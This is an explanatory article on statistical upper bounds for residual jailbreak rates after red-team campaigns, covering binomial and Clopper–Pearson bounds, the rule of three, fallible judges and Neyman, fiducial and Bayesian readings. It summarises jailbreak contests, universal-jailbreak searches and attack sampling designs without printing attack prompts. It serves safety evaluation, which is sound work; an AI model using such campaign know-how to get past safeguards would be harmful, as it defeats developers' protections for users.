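# Upper confidence bounds on residual jailbreak rates after a finite red-team campaign: Neyman, fiducial and Bayesian reporting

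## Red-team campaigns and the rate they leave unknown

Developers of AI models test their safeguards by asking people, and increasingly programs, to break them. Each such test, called a red-team campaign, consists of a finite number of attempts to jailbreak one model with one set of safeguards. Against a well-defended model, it may end with very few successes or none. Statisticians have standard ways to turn that count into an upper bound on the rate at which further attempts would succeed. The bound is easy to calculate but harder to interpret, because Neyman, fiducial and Bayesian statisticians can arrive at practically the same number and mean different things by it.

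Safeguards are the technical measures a developer uses to keep a model from giving people dangerous output, including people who work hard to get it. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), an announcement from the research non-profit FAR.AI, lists refusal training, input and output filters, and monitors that read the model's reasoning before it answers. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, also counts access controls and offline monitoring among its layers. Layering affects how successes are counted, because an attempt can get past the model's own refusal and still fail at the output filter.

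A jailbreak is an input or conversation that gets a model to produce output its safeguards are meant to prevent. Jailbreaks differ greatly in how much harm they enable. Anthropic's draft severity scale for cybersecurity jailbreaks has five bands, from informational to critical, each intended to be several times more serious than the one below. Some testers look only for a universal jailbreak, a reusable technique that works on most of the harmful requests in a field; FAR.AI sets the threshold at three quarters. "No universal jailbreak found" is therefore a much weaker result than "no jailbreak found", and readers of a press summary can easily confuse the two.

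### Who runs campaigns

Developers run many red-team campaigns themselves. OpenAI describes internal and external jailbreak testing of its GPT-6 Astra model, new rounds of automated red-teaming, and regression tests against jailbreaks from earlier periods. Governments also take part. In one exercise, a team at the UK AI Security Institute searched for universal jailbreaks in OpenAI's biosecurity safeguards. OpenAI gave the institute far more help than an ordinary attacker gets: prototypes of its safeguards, model variants with certain guardrails removed, and access to the reasoning of its safety monitors.

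Outside companies and non-profits do much of the rest. The security company Gray Swan runs public contests with prize money, and private ones for AI developers, where participants are vetted and sign nondisclosure agreements. Kahn (2026) reports in *AI security company Gray Swan relaunches its red teaming contest* that the best performer on the company's original platform was a lawyer from Melbourne. FAR.AI tests models before release for many developers, according to Gleave, who leads the organisation, in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It*. Gleave adds that OpenAI and Anthropic run bug bounties, which pay outsiders who report jailbreaks for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Bounties help find jailbreaks, but on their own they can't be used to estimate a rate, because people report their successes and nobody records how many attempts failed.

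### From a count to a rate

A red-team campaign should record its failed attempts as well as its successes. The statistical analysis uses the number of attempts, n, and the number of successes, k. An attempt is whatever unit the organisers count as one trial, such as a message, a conversation or a prompt. A success is an attempt that the judges decide produced the prohibited output at a stated level of severity.

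Those two numbers describe attempts that testers have already made, but a developer deciding whether to release the model wants to know about future attempts. The residual jailbreak rate, p, is the probability that an attempt drawn from a stated source succeeds against the current system. It is called "residual" because developers usually patch what testers find, so p concerns whatever remains after patching.

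The definition includes the phrase "from a stated source" because a jailbreak rate depends on where the attacks come from. Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026), in *AI Security Leaderboard*, the technical report behind FAR.AI's announcement, ran two pools of attacks against the same models. A program assembled 1,000 attacks largely at random from a stock of known components, and one experienced red-teamer assembled another 500 by hand from the same stock. Against Grok 4.5, 63 of the random attacks (6.3%) were universal in at least one field of misuse, compared with 385 of the hand-made ones (77%). For Gemini 3.1 Pro, the shares were 1.8% and 46%. Grok 4.5 therefore has no single jailbreak rate, and a report that gives a rate without the source of the attacks is incomplete.

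Public trackers now publish such rates routinely. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* gives the results of a contest that ran from 16 to 27 November 2026, in which testers sent 5.7 million messages to 26 models and broke them 157,308 times. With each message as one attempt, that is a rate of 2.8%. The hardest model to break, GPT-6.1 Terra, had a rate of 0.3%, and the easiest, Nemotron 3.5 Super VL, 11.4%. Developers sometimes state the complement instead. On its own set of cybersecurity jailbreak tests, OpenAI reports, Astra refuses 91.5% of requests, against 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. (The remaining 8.5% need not all be successes in the sense used here, because OpenAI describes further safeguards beyond the model's own refusals.)

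A well-defended model's jailbreak rate can be a few percent per attempt or a few tenths of a percent. When a contest yields thousands of breaks, the observed share k/n is a reasonable starting estimate of the rate under contest conditions. The rate is harder to estimate when a smaller campaign finds no breaks.

### A campaign with no successes

Suppose 50 testers each make 20 attempts to jailbreak a model, and all 1,000 attempts fail. The observed success rate is 0/1,000, but this does not prove that the safeguards cannot be broken.

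If the true rate is 0.1%, each attempt fails with probability 0.999, and the probability that 1,000 attempts all fail is 0.999^1000, or about 0.368. About 37% of such campaigns would therefore find nothing, even though the model can be jailbroken. The same calculation gives the following results for other rates.

| True rate p | Successes to expect in 1,000 attempts | Chance of finding none |
|---|---|---|
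| 0.01% | 0.1 | 90% |
| 0.1% | 1 | 37% |
| 0.3% | 3 | 5% |
| 1% | 10 | 0.004% |

The clean result is strong evidence against a jailbreak rate of 1%, at which only about one campaign in 23,000 would find no jailbreaks. It is hardly any evidence against a rate of 0.01%, at which most campaigns would find none. Gray Swan's testers achieved a rate of 0.3% against the hardest model in their contest. If the invented campaign's attempts were like theirs, it would have about a one in twenty chance of finding no jailbreaks in a model that the contest testers did break.

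Davies (2025) reports in *State of Jailbreaks* that, as of that December, the UK AI Security Institute's testers had jailbroken every system they tried, though the time this took had risen for some models from ten minutes to seven hours within half a year. A campaign whose budget ran out after six hours would have recorded no success against a model that took seven.

A more recent case is much like the invented one. Timm and colleagues ran 1,000 random attacks, and none was universal against Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol. (Each trial was a reusable attack tried on several requests, so it covered more than one message.) The report states that this result "does not guarantee security", and the announcement calls it "not a certificate of safety". This is partly because the team drew the attacks from a stock of components that allows more than 100 million combinations, and left out every method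 that adapts to the target's responses. A random sample of 1,000 can support a statement about those combinations, but not about methods outside that pool.

### The binomial model

The 37% came from a model of how campaigns produce their counts. Under the binomial model, the probability of exactly k successes in n attempts is

P(k) = C(n, k) × p^k × (1 − p)^(n − k),

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose which k of the n attempts are the successful ones. For k = 0 the first two factors equal 1, and only (1 − p)^n is left. With p = 0.001 and n = 1,000 that is the 0.368 above.

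The formula holds under three conditions. The first is that the number of attempts, n, is fixed beforehand. If the organisers of the hypothetical campaign would have stopped at the first success, or continued past 1,000 attempts had the result looked less tidy, they could have reported a different range of results, and the binomial probabilities no longer describe it.

The rate p also has to stay the same for every attempt. If the developer tightens a filter halfway through a campaign of 1,000 attempts, only the last 500 were made against the current system.

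Finally, the attempts have to be independent, meaning that, given p, the outcome of one attempt carries no information about the outcome of another. This is the condition the invented campaign most obviously may violate. A tester who uses all 20 attempts on small variations of one idea has made something closer to one attempt than 20, and 50 testers who have all read the same forum posts are not quite independent of each other either. In Gray Swan's November contest, 1,179 of the 4,508 testers accounted for all the breaks, which gives some reason to suspect that attempts by the same person tend to have the same outcome.

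These worries also apply outside jailbreak testing. *Two Conformal Constructions for Adaptive Within-Document AI-Text Screening* (2026), on software that flags AI-written text, uses the same zero-count formula to bound the false-alarm rate on human-written documents. It warns that stopping an audit because of its results calls for a different procedure, and that shared authorship among the documents can invalidate the model. Few real campaigns will meet all three conditions, but the binomial model is still the natural starting point because it shows how much evidence 1,000 attempts would provide if they were independent.

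### What 0.30% means to three readers

Under the binomial model, the 95% upper confidence bound for the invented campaign is about 0.30%, or three successes per 1,000 attempts. An upper confidence bound is computed by a rule that is guaranteed, over repeated campaigns, to give a number below the true rate at most a stated share of the time, here 5%. The bound, derived later, is roughly the rate in the table at which a campaign of this size finds nothing one time in twenty.

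Timm and colleagues rely on the same arithmetic. They measure robustness by what an attacker would have to spend to find a universal jailbreak. With no recorded successes, that cost would be infinite, so they replace the zero with its 95% upper confidence bound, about three, and get a minimum cost of $14,200. They write that they are "95% confident" that an attacker would have to spend at least this much, if a universal jailbreak exists. Statisticians disagree about what such a statement means.

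In the Neyman interpretation, named after the statistician Jerzy Neyman, the 95% applies to the procedure. If organisers repeatedly ran campaigns and computed the bound the same way each time, at least 95% of the bounds would lie at or above the true rate. The interpretation assigns no probability to the rate being below 0.30% in this particular campaign, because the rate is a fixed number that is either below 0.30% or not.

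A fiducial reader, in the tradition of Ronald Fisher, wants a probability for p itself without assuming anything about p in advance. The table gives the chance of an empty campaign at each rate, and this reader converts those chances into a probability distribution over the rate, given an empty campaign. On this reading, there is a 37% probability that p exceeds 0.1% and a 5% probability that it exceeds 0.30%. Statisticians dispute whether this conversion is justified.

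A Bayesian reader starts from a prior, a probability distribution that describes how plausible each value of p is before the campaign, and updates it with the campaign's data to get a posterior. Suppose only two rates are possible, 0.1% and 0.3%, and the reader thinks them equally likely. A campaign of 1,000 attempts with no successes has a 37% chance under the lower rate and a 5% chance under the higher one, so the reader's probability for the lower rate rises from 50% to 88%. A reader who started at 10% would end at 45%. For a Bayesian, then, the 0.30% bound is meaningful only together with a prior. If the prior spreads belief evenly over every rate from 0 to 100%, the posterior puts 95% of its probability below about 0.30%. A reader who has watched three earlier versions of the model break within an hour is unlikely to start from that prior, and may get a higher bound from the same 1,000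 failed attempts.

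## Deciding what counts as an attempt and as a success

The invented campaign's 0.30% can be interpreted only once the organisers have specified what counts as one attempt, where the attempts come from, how bad an output must be to count as a success, and which version of the model and its safeguards they tested. They should settle this before testing starts, because afterwards they may be tempted to pick the definitions that give the smallest number. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, points out that the scoring rule, the threat model, the sampling protocol and the source of the attacks can each change the rate even when the model stays the same.

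### The unit of trial

Suppose each of the 1,000 attempts in the invented campaign was a conversation in which the tester sent ten messages. The organisers could describe the same clean result in four ways.

| Unit | Trials, all failed | 95% upper bound | The bound is on the chance that |
|---|---|---|---|
| Message | 10,000 | 0.030% | one message succeeds |
| Conversation | 1,000 | 0.30% | one conversation succeeds |
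| Tester | 50 | 5.8% | a tester succeeds at least once in 20 conversations |
| Campaign | 1 | 95% | a campaign of this size succeeds at least once |

Each bound is the rate at which a clean result would have only a 5% chance. The rows are consistent with each other. If attempts are independent and each succeeds with probability p, the chance of at least one success in K attempts is

1 − (1 − p)^K,

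and with p = 0.30% and K = 20 that comes to 5.8%. A press release could still quote the first row, which sounds nearly 200 times better than the third.

Messages are usually a poor unit. The early messages in a long conversation may only set up a later one, and counting each of them as a failed attempt lowers the measured jailbreak rate. Conversations are a more natural unit, though 20 conversations by one tester may be so similar that only a count by tester is safe to rely on.

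Published figures mix these units. Gray Swan's November contest gave breaks per message. Its benchmark of safeguards against chemical misuse, which includes single-turn and multi-turn attacks, gives the chance of a break within one attempt. The listed figures are 1.4% for GPT-6.2 Astra and 5.7% for Gemini 4 Neon. A reader can compare those two figures with each other, but not with the contest's per-message rates. FAR.AI gives its results in dollars. According to *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard*, a reliable jailbreak cost under $300 for both Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro.

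Kaur gives a reason to consider whole campaigns as units, even though the 95% bound in the campaign row excludes almost nothing. Suppose a skilled team would break a badly protected model 90% of the time and a well protected one 10% of the time. If the team fails, the odds that the model is well protected rise by a factor of nine. To get the same shift from fixed prompts that succeed once in 1,000 tries on the worse model and once in 2,000 on the better one, a tester would need about 4,400 failed prompts. The argument's weak point is that the 90% and 10% are Kaur's illustrative values. To learn such rates, a developer would have to test the team against many models of known quality, and few developers could do that.

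### Four flagged prompts out of 328

Anthropic's 2023 model card for Claude 2 doesn't specify whether an attempt is a prompt or a single response. Anthropic tested the model on 328 prompts, sampled five responses to each, and reported 4 flagged prompts. The test therefore involved two rates, the chance that at least one of a prompt's five responses is flagged and the chance that a single response is flagged.

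If a prompt counted as flagged when at least one of its five responses was flagged, a reader can calculate the first rate. The observed share is 4/328, or 1.2%. If the prompts are a random sample from some larger source, the 95% upper confidence bound is 2.8%.

The second rate can't be calculated from "4 of 328". The four flagged prompts could have produced anywhere from 4 to 20 flagged responses out of 1,640, so the share of flagged responses could be anywhere from 0.24% to 1.2%. Solving 1 − (1 − p)^5 = 4/328 gives p = 0.25%, but this assumes that all 328 prompts were equally likely to produce a flagged response. A prompt that gets through once will often get through again, so the true share could easily be several times higher.

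The relevant rate depends on the attacker. Someone who can press "regenerate" four times faces the per-prompt rate, while someone whose account gets suspended after the first suspicious request faces something closer to the per-response rate. If the card had included a column with the number of flagged responses for each prompt, readers could have computed both rates.

### Where the attempts come from

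If the organisers invite whoever is available and let them try whatever they like, the attempts have no stated source. The campaign can still find jailbreaks, but the jailbreak rate p has no clear meaning.

Researchers who certify language models deal with this by defining the source as a probability distribution and sampling from it. *How Catastrophic Is Your LLM?* (Wang, Chaudhary and colleagues, 2026) does so for conversations. According to a summary of the same name by members of the team, each point in a graph is a prompt, and lines connect prompts with related meanings, so a walk through the graph resembles a conversation that moves from one topic to a neighbouring one.

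The team drew conversations from this graph in three ways, meant to represent increasingly capable attackers. It drew prompts independently for the weakest attacker, drew sequences along connected paths for the next, and for the strongest chose each step based on the previous ones, steering towards a harmful request. A separate ChatGPT-based judge labelled the responses as catastrophic or not, and the team computed lower and upper bounds from the counts with the Clopper–Pearson method, the same exact binomial method that gave the 0.30%.

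Each bound applies to one model, one subject area and one distribution for sampling conversations. For DeepSeek-R1 on cybercrime, the lower bound exceeded 70% under one of these distributions. Claude Sonnet 4 and Nova Premier came out safer than the other models, while DeepSeek-R1 and Mistral-Large came out riskier.

Certification of this kind takes far fewer samples to show that a model is bad, which requires a high lower bound, than to show that it is good, which requires a low upper bound. Nine successes in nine independent draws put a one-sided 95% lower bound at 72%, whereas it takes about 1,000 failures in a row to bring the upper bound down to 0.30%.

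*Lumos* (2025) makes the same idea programmable. The tester writes a short program that defines which pieces a prompt may contain and the probability of each. The software draws prompts independently from that definition, and can build conversations by placing each new question after the earlier questions and answers. Anyone with the program can draw a fresh sample from the same distribution, which is hard to do with 50 human testers.

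*Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (2026) samples a model's responses and computes 99% intervals for the probability of a harmful one at two settings of temperature, which controls how random the model's word choice is. Where the sample contained no harmful responses, the lower bound was zero, because such a sample cannot rule out that the probability is zero.

The invented campaign could borrow this design without replacing its testers. The organisers would list, say, 400 prohibited tasks and the people qualified to take part. They would draw 50 people at random, give each of them 20 tasks drawn at random, and limit each conversation to ten messages. Then p is the chance that a randomly drawn person from the list, working on a randomly drawn task, gets the prohibited output within ten messages. Testers would have less freedom, however. A talented tester who spots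 a weakness in the third conversation would have to carry on with the assigned tasks, and might find fewer jailbreaks than if left alone. Organisers who want both a free search and a defined p could run the free search first, patch what it finds, and then run the random sample on the patched system.

The definition also has to name the system tested. Anthropic writes that the classifiers that block dangerous cybersecurity requests to Claude Fable 5 might change in response to feedback. It can also adjust their "safety margin", the range of probably harmless requests they block as a precaution, which it made wider for Fable 5 than for earlier models. Either change could alter the jailbreak rate while the model's name stays the same. A report should therefore give the version of the model and of each filter, the temperature, and the date. If the testers worked on a variant with some guardrails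 removed, as the UK AI Security Institute did with one from OpenAI, the bound applies to that variant.

### Repeated sampling and the test for success

Because models answer with some randomness, a request that fails once may succeed on the fortieth try. To measure this effect, Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, sent 50 harmful requests from a standard set to Llama 2-7B-Chat, a small and fairly old open model. They sent each request 100 times with no jailbreak applied, and counted it as a success if at least one response passed the test for success.

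They applied several such tests. An automatic check for refusal phrases gave a success rate of 100%, meaning every request got at least one response without a listed refusal phrase. The rate was 80% with a trained classifier, 50% with a language model that graded how specific and convincing each answer was, and about 42% when one of the researchers read the responses informally. Some responses that passed were incoherent text containing words from the request.

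When the same team sent the unchanged requests only once, all three automatic tests gave zero successes out of 50. This is consistent with the team's result for 100 tries. If every response had a 0.7% chance of success, half of the requests would succeed within 100 tries, but a single round of 50 would still have about a 70% chance of producing no successes. Nguyen and colleagues caution that their figure for 100 tries is not an estimate of the per-response rate, since some requests are harder than others. Still, the calculation shows that zero successes in a single round of 50 would not rule out a rate high enough for half of the requests to succeed within 100 tries.

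The success test can also reverse a comparison between attacks. In the team's main experiment, which covered eight attack methods and three models, one method ranked first under the refusal check, at 96.0%, and last under the graded judge, at 2.7%. The researchers reviewed 50 of its responses and found that 31 restated the request instead of answering it. The graded judge was not always stricter, since another method scored 37.3% with it and zero with the classifier. The number of tries also mattered. On one model, a method that led a rival by 32 percentage points fell 50 points behind after the team changed how many responses each method was allowed and how the search was arranged.

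Some of the variation comes from the judge. Monteuuis, Chen and Petit (2026) ran four automated attack methods against five open models and used two language models as judges. They collected repeated verdicts on each attack and counted a success only if every verdict was "harmful". Requiring ten verdicts instead of one lowered the measured success rates by 12 to 24 percentage points; one method dropped from 96% to 80%. The drop disappeared when they removed the randomness from the judge, so it had come from inconsistent verdicts on the same attack. Turning up the judge's randomness lowered one method's ten-verdict success rate from 86% to 32%. The evaluation sets were small, in places only ten prompts, so the exact sizes of these effects are uncertain.

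Monteuuis and colleagues recommend more than five verdicts per attack, all of which must agree. This rule suits a researcher who wants to know whether a new attack really works, because it removes lucky successes. A developer who wants an upper bound on the jailbreak rate should worry instead about real successes that the judge misses, which the rule makes more common.

### Correcting for a fallible judge

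Suppose a judge reviews all 1,000 conversations in the invented campaign and flags none. The judge's sensitivity, s, is the share of real successes that it flags, and its specificity, c, is the share of failed attempts that it does not flag.

An attempt can receive a flag in two ways. It may succeed and get caught, which happens with probability s × p, or it may fail and trigger a false alarm, which happens with probability (1 − c) × (1 − p). Adding these gives the rate of flags that the organisers observe in the long run:

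r = s × p + (1 − c) × (1 − p).

Nguyen and colleagues use the same formula to explain why a reported success rate can differ from the real one. Solving it for p gives

p = (r − (1 − c)) / (s + c − 1),

provided that s + c is greater than 1, which means that the judge flags real successes more often than it flags failures.

With no flags in 1,000 attempts, the 95% upper bound on r is 0.30%. If the judge never raises a false alarm (c = 1), the formula reduces to p = r/s, so if the judge catches 80% of real successes, the bound on the jailbreak rate rises to 0.30%/0.8, or about 0.37%. A direct calculation gives the same bound. Each attempt stays unflagged with probability 1 − 0.8p, and when p is 0.37%, the probability that all 1,000 attempts stay unflagged is 5%.

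The organisers can ignore any false alarms from the judge when computing an upper bound. The false-alarm term in the formula is never negative, so r is at least s × p, and p is at most r/s whatever the specificity. Using the full formula would lower the bound by subtracting an allowance for false alarms that never occurred. With an assumed false-alarm rate of 0.1%, the bound would be 0.25%. An assumed rate of 1% would give a negative jailbreak rate, which suggests that the assumption was wrong, because such a judge would have flagged about ten of the 1,000 conversations.

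False alarms matter more when the campaign produces flags, and more still when a unit combines many responses. Nguyen and colleagues calculate that a judge with a 1% false-alarm rate and 50 independent chances per request would wrongly count 39.5% of requests as successes. People can remove such errors by reading every flagged response, but they can't recover missed successes that way because nobody reads the unflagged responses.

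The unanimity rule can miss most real successes. If a judge labels a real success "harmful" 80% of the time, and its verdicts on the same response are independent, all ten verdicts will be "harmful" only 11% of the time. With s = 0.11, the bound for the invented campaign rises to about 2.8%. For this purpose, it would be better to flag a response after any single "harmful" verdict and have a person check it.

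### When the sensitivity is itself an estimate

The value s = 0.8 is an estimate. Typically the organisers have tested the judge on responses that experts labelled as successes, and it caught, say, 80 out of 100. That count is also binomial, and dividing by 0.8 ignores its uncertainty.

A simple remedy is to split the permitted 5% error between the two estimates. The organisers compute a 97.5% upper bound on the flag rate, which is 0.37% for 1,000 unflagged attempts, and a 97.5% lower bound on the sensitivity, which is 71% for 80 out of 100. Each bound fails at most 2.5% of the time, so the chance that either fails is at most 5%. Dividing the flag-rate bound by the sensitivity bound gives 0.52%, a valid 95% upper bound on the jailbreak rate.

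| Known successes the judge caught | 97.5% lower bound on s | Upper bound on p |
|---|---|---|
| 16 of 20 | 56% | 0.65% |
| 80 of 100 | 71% | 0.52% |
| 800 of 1,000 | 77% | 0.48% |

The judge caught 80% in every row, so the bounds differ only because the organisers had different numbers of labelled successes. With this division of the error, even an unlimited number would bring the bound no lower than 0.46%. Organisers with plenty of labelled cases can get a slightly lower bound by giving most of the 5% to the campaign, as long as they decide on the division beforehand.

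This way of dividing the error probability is called a Bonferroni correction. *Risk-certified prompt optimization for LLM-as-a-judge guardrails* (2026) combines it with Clopper–Pearson bounds for a related problem, in which developers try several instructions for a judge and certify the judge's errors on labelled data. If a team tests ten versions of a judge on the same 100 cases and keeps the best, that version will look better than it is because luck helped it score well. Dividing the error probability among all ten versions corrects for this.

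The labelled successes also have to resemble those the campaign might produce, which is harder to ensure. A well-defended model yields hardly any successes to label, so the organisers have to take them from older models or from versions without safeguards. A new jailbreak might produce output in a form new to the judge, whose sensitivity could then be much lower than 80%. None of the bounds in the table accounts for this. Experts could check for missed successes by reading a random sample of the unflagged conversations, but at rates well below 1% they would need to read a great many before finding one.

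### Severity and separate bounds

The judge also needs to know how serious an output must be to count as a success. Outside testers and developers often disagree about this after the fact. Gleave complains that AI developers listen to reports of jailbreaks but contest their severity. If the organisers choose the threshold after seeing the results, they can count an unwelcome success as a failure by calling it minor, and the bound loses its guarantee.

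A shared scale would help, and in November 2026 the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body founded by AI developers, proposed one. Ferreira (2026) reports in *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains* that the scheme resembles CVSS, which security specialists use to score software flaws, and grades a jailbreak by the capability it gives an attacker, its scope and how easy it is to deploy.

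Anthropic's draft scale for cybersecurity scores a jailbreak on four axes: how far it takes attackers beyond their existing tools, how many kinds of task it works on, how little effort it takes to turn it into a working attack, and how easily an attacker could find it. The sum of the scores gives a provisional level, which reviewers may raise but not lower.

Scales like these grade a technique, whereas the binomial model counts attempts. One conversation can show how useful an output would be to an attacker, but not whether the same technique works on twenty other tasks. To grade every attempt, red-teamers would have to score usefulness alone or follow up every success with further tests.

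Severity grades can also change over time. Anthropic gives the example of a jailbreak that gets a model to find the software flaw Log4Shell. This would have been serious in December 2021, before other tools could find the flaw. Today every scanner detects it, so the jailbreak adds no capability and its severity level is zero. A bound on "severe" jailbreaks from one year therefore may not be comparable with a bound from another.

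With a usable grade for each attempt, the organisers could report a separate bound for each level of severity. If they define the levels cumulatively ("low or worse", "medium or worse" and so on), a campaign with no successes needs no correction for reporting several bounds. A success at a higher level is also a success at the lowest one, so the bound of 0.30% for "low or worse" covers them all. If there are successes at some levels and the organisers want all the bounds to hold together, they have to divide the error again. With four levels and an error of 1.25% for each, a level with no successes gets a bound of 0.44%.

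But the 0.30% bound applies only to critical jailbreaks in the mix of tasks that the testers attempted. If only 200 of the 1,000 conversations sought output that would count as critical, the other 800 provide little evidence about how the safeguards handle such requests. Using those 200 alone, the bound on the success rate of critical requests is 1.5%. The judge's sensitivity may also differ for critical outputs, and measuring it would require a collection of real ones, which a careful developer may not want to keep.

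## Computing the Neyman upper bound

Clopper and Pearson (1934), in *The use of confidence or fiducial limits*, gave the standard rule for turning k successes in n attempts into an upper bound on the jailbreak rate p. They wanted limits that would be correct in a chosen share of repeated samples. Statisticians now describe the method as inverting a test.

### Inverting a test

To compute the Neyman upper bound, the organisers choose a threshold α in advance, usually 5%. They reject any candidate rate at which the probability of k or fewer successes is below α, where k is the number of successes observed. In the invented campaign, all 1,000 attempts failed. If each attempt had a 0.4% chance of success, the probability of that result would be 0.996^1000, or 1.8%, so the organisers reject 0.4%. They can't reject 0.2%, because the probability of no successes at that rate is 13.5%.

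If they repeat the test for every rate from 0 to 100%, the low rates survive and the high ones don't. The upper confidence bound U is the highest survivor, which is the largest p for which

P(K ≤ k) = Σ C(n, i) × p^i × (1 − p)^(n − i) ≥ α, with i running from 0 to k.

Here K is the number of successes in n attempts at rate p. The sum falls steadily as p rises, so it crosses α at only one value of p. *Sequential Membership Inference Attacks* (2026), a paper on privacy attacks against models, defines this value of p as the smallest at which the sum is at most α.

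The test treats the rate as high until the data rule that out. Neyman (1977), in *Frequentist Probability and Frequentist Statistics*, explains this kind of choice with a chemical that may cause cancer. The manufacturer most wants to avoid condemning a harmless chemical, while the user most wants to avoid trusting a harmful one, so they test opposite hypotheses. An upper bound on a jailbreak rate corresponds to the user's test, where the hypothesis is that the chemical is harmful.

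With α = 5%, fewer than 5% of campaigns can give a bound below the true rate, whatever that rate is. The bound is below the true rate only if the organisers have rejected that rate. They reject a rate when the count is at or below a cut-off, and they choose the cut-off so that a count that low has a probability below α if the rate is the true one.

Suppose one of the 1,000 attempts had succeeded. The bound is then the solution of

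(1 − p)^1000 + 1,000 × p × (1 − p)^999 = 0.05,

which a computer finds to be 0.47%. At that rate, 0.9% of campaigns find no jailbreak and 4.1% find exactly one.

| Successes in 1,000 attempts | Observed rate | 95% upper bound |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 0.30% |
| 1 | 0.1% | 0.47% |
| 2 | 0.2% | 0.63% |
| 3 | 0.3% | 0.77% |

Most software computes these bounds from the Beta distribution, a family of distributions on the range 0 to 1. The bound is the 1 − α quantile of Beta(k + 1, n − k). This works because, if we draw n random numbers between 0 and 1 and count each one below p as a successful attempt, there are at most k successes exactly when the (k + 1)th smallest number is at least p. That number follows a Beta(k + 1, n − k) distribution. For k = 0 and n = 1000, the spreadsheet formula BETA.INV(0.95, 1, 1000) returns 0.00299.

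The Clopper–Pearson bound can be computed as a quantile of a Beta distribution, which can cause confusion because Bayesians use Beta distributions as priors. *RubricWorld* (2026), which uses these bounds to decide whether to accept changes to a language model's grading instructions, notes that the Beta quantile is only a way to compute the bound and does not represent a prior.

### The rule of three

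When there are no successes, only the first term of the sum remains. Setting (1 − U)^n equal to α gives

U = 1 − α^(1/n).

For n = 1,000 and α = 0.05, this is 0.2991%, the 0.30% quoted so far.

When U is small, a further approximation makes the bound easy to compute mentally. Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − U) = ln 0.05 = −2.996, and ln(1 − U) is close to −U, so the bound is about 3/n. Hanley and Lippman-Hand presented this "rule of three" to doctors in 1983. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommended it to surgeons reporting series of keyhole operations with no complications.

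Eypasch and colleagues give the rule for n above 30. At n = 30 it gives 10%, against an exact bound of 9.5%, and the gap shrinks quickly as n grows. *The First Positive*, an article on interpreting medical tests, compares 3/13,000 with the exact 2.9954/13,000. The approximation is always slightly above the exact bound, so it is conservative. The "about three" that Timm and colleagues substituted for zero in their minimum cost of an attack also comes from this rule.

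The bound of about 3/n is for 95% confidence. It is about 2.3/n at 90% confidence and about 4.6/n at 99%, which gives 0.23% and 0.46% for the hypothetical campaign.

### One-sided and two-sided bounds

For 0 successes in 1,000 attempts, a statistics package's "95% confidence interval" will probably have an upper limit of 0.37%. This interval is two-sided, allowing a 2.5% chance of error at each end. For 0 successes in n attempts, its upper limit is 1 − 0.025^(1/n), or about 3.7/n.

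With no successes, the lower limit is zero, which can't be too high, so the 2.5% error allowance for the lower end is unused. The 0.37% is therefore a 97.5% upper bound. Both numbers are correct, but a report has to state which one it gives. For no harmful outputs in 520 prompts, Kaur gives the one-sided bound of 0.57% rather than the two-sided limit of 0.71%.

The organisers should also choose between the one-sided bound and the two-sided interval before testing. Suppose they plan to report the bound if no attempt succeeds and the interval otherwise. If the true rate is 0.3%, 5% of campaigns would be clean and give a bound just below the true rate. In about another 1% of campaigns, eight or more attempts would succeed, and the interval's lower limit would be above the true rate. The reported range would therefore miss the true rate in about 6% of campaigns, rather than the intended 5%.

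### What the 95% guarantees

Neyman's *Outline of a Theory of Statistical Estimation* (1937) sets out what such limits guarantee. One of its examples is a buyer of manufactured goods who wants an upper limit on the percentage of defective items in a batch, a problem much like the developer's.

Before the campaign, nobody knows how many attempts will succeed, so the bound is a random quantity, and the probability that it will come out at or above the fixed jailbreak rate is at least 95%, whatever that rate is. (Neyman's original definition asks for exactly 95%. Counts move in whole steps, so a rule for them usually has to settle for "at least", as the 1977 paper acknowledges.)

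After the campaign, the computed upper bound and the true jailbreak rate are both fixed. Neyman asks whether the stated probability still applies to the particular case, and writes that the answer "is obviously in the negative". The paper compares the statistician to the organiser of a game of chance, whose long-run share of wins is the same however the gamblers bet. Seeing where the roulette ball has stopped doesn't help the organiser guess what the gamblers bet on.

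*Outline of a Theory of Statistical Estimation* requires the data to follow the probability law the statistician assumed, which here is the binomial model. *Two Conformal Constructions for Adaptive Within-Document AI-Text Screening* notes that the zero-count bound is not a prediction that the next audit will also find nothing.

### The objection from the release decision

A developer deciding whether to release a model wants to know how likely it is that the model's jailbreak rate is above 0.30%, given that the campaign found no jailbreaks. Neyman's guarantee doesn't give this probability. Among campaigns that find no jailbreaks, the bound can be wrong far more than 5% of the time.

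Suppose a regulator receives results for 1,000 models, each tested with 1,000 jailbreak attempts. The true jailbreak rate is 0.4% for 900 of the models and 0.01% for the other 100. About 16 of the worse models and 90 of the better ones have no successful jailbreaks, and all of them get an upper bound of 0.30%. Any model with at least one success gets a bound of 0.47% or more, which is above its true rate. The bound is therefore too low for 16 models out of 1,000, well within the permitted 5%. But it is too low for about 15% of the models with no successes, and these are the results that companies will be keenest to publish. With 990 worse models and 10 better ones, that share would be two thirds.

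Neyman replies in the 1977 paper that statistics should guide "inductive behavior", a phrase chosen in contrast to Fisher's "inductive reasoning". The aim is to act on data in a way that keeps errors rare in the long run, even when the problems differ. Neyman imagines a long series of studies in fields such as astronomy, highway traffic and radiation biology, each with its own accepted error rate, and argues that the overall frequency of errors will be close to the average of those rates. A regulator who always acts on valid 95% bounds will be wrong in roughly 5% of cases at most, whether or not they all concern jailbreaks.

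The paper also contains a partial answer to the point about the mix of good and bad models. A clinic measures the blood sugar of thousands of patients, whose true levels follow some distribution. If the clinic knew that distribution, it could use Bayes's formula to improve each estimate. But it sees only measurements, all subject to error, and inferring the distribution from them is itself a hard problem. Neyman praises Herbert Robbins's empirical Bayes methods, which attempt it. A regulator is in the same position, because it sees counts of successes and never the true rates. The example above assumes that the 900 and the 100 are known.

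This is a good reply for a regulator who makes many decisions of similar weight, but it is less satisfying for a developer deciding on a single release, especially if one error could do more damage than all the others combined.

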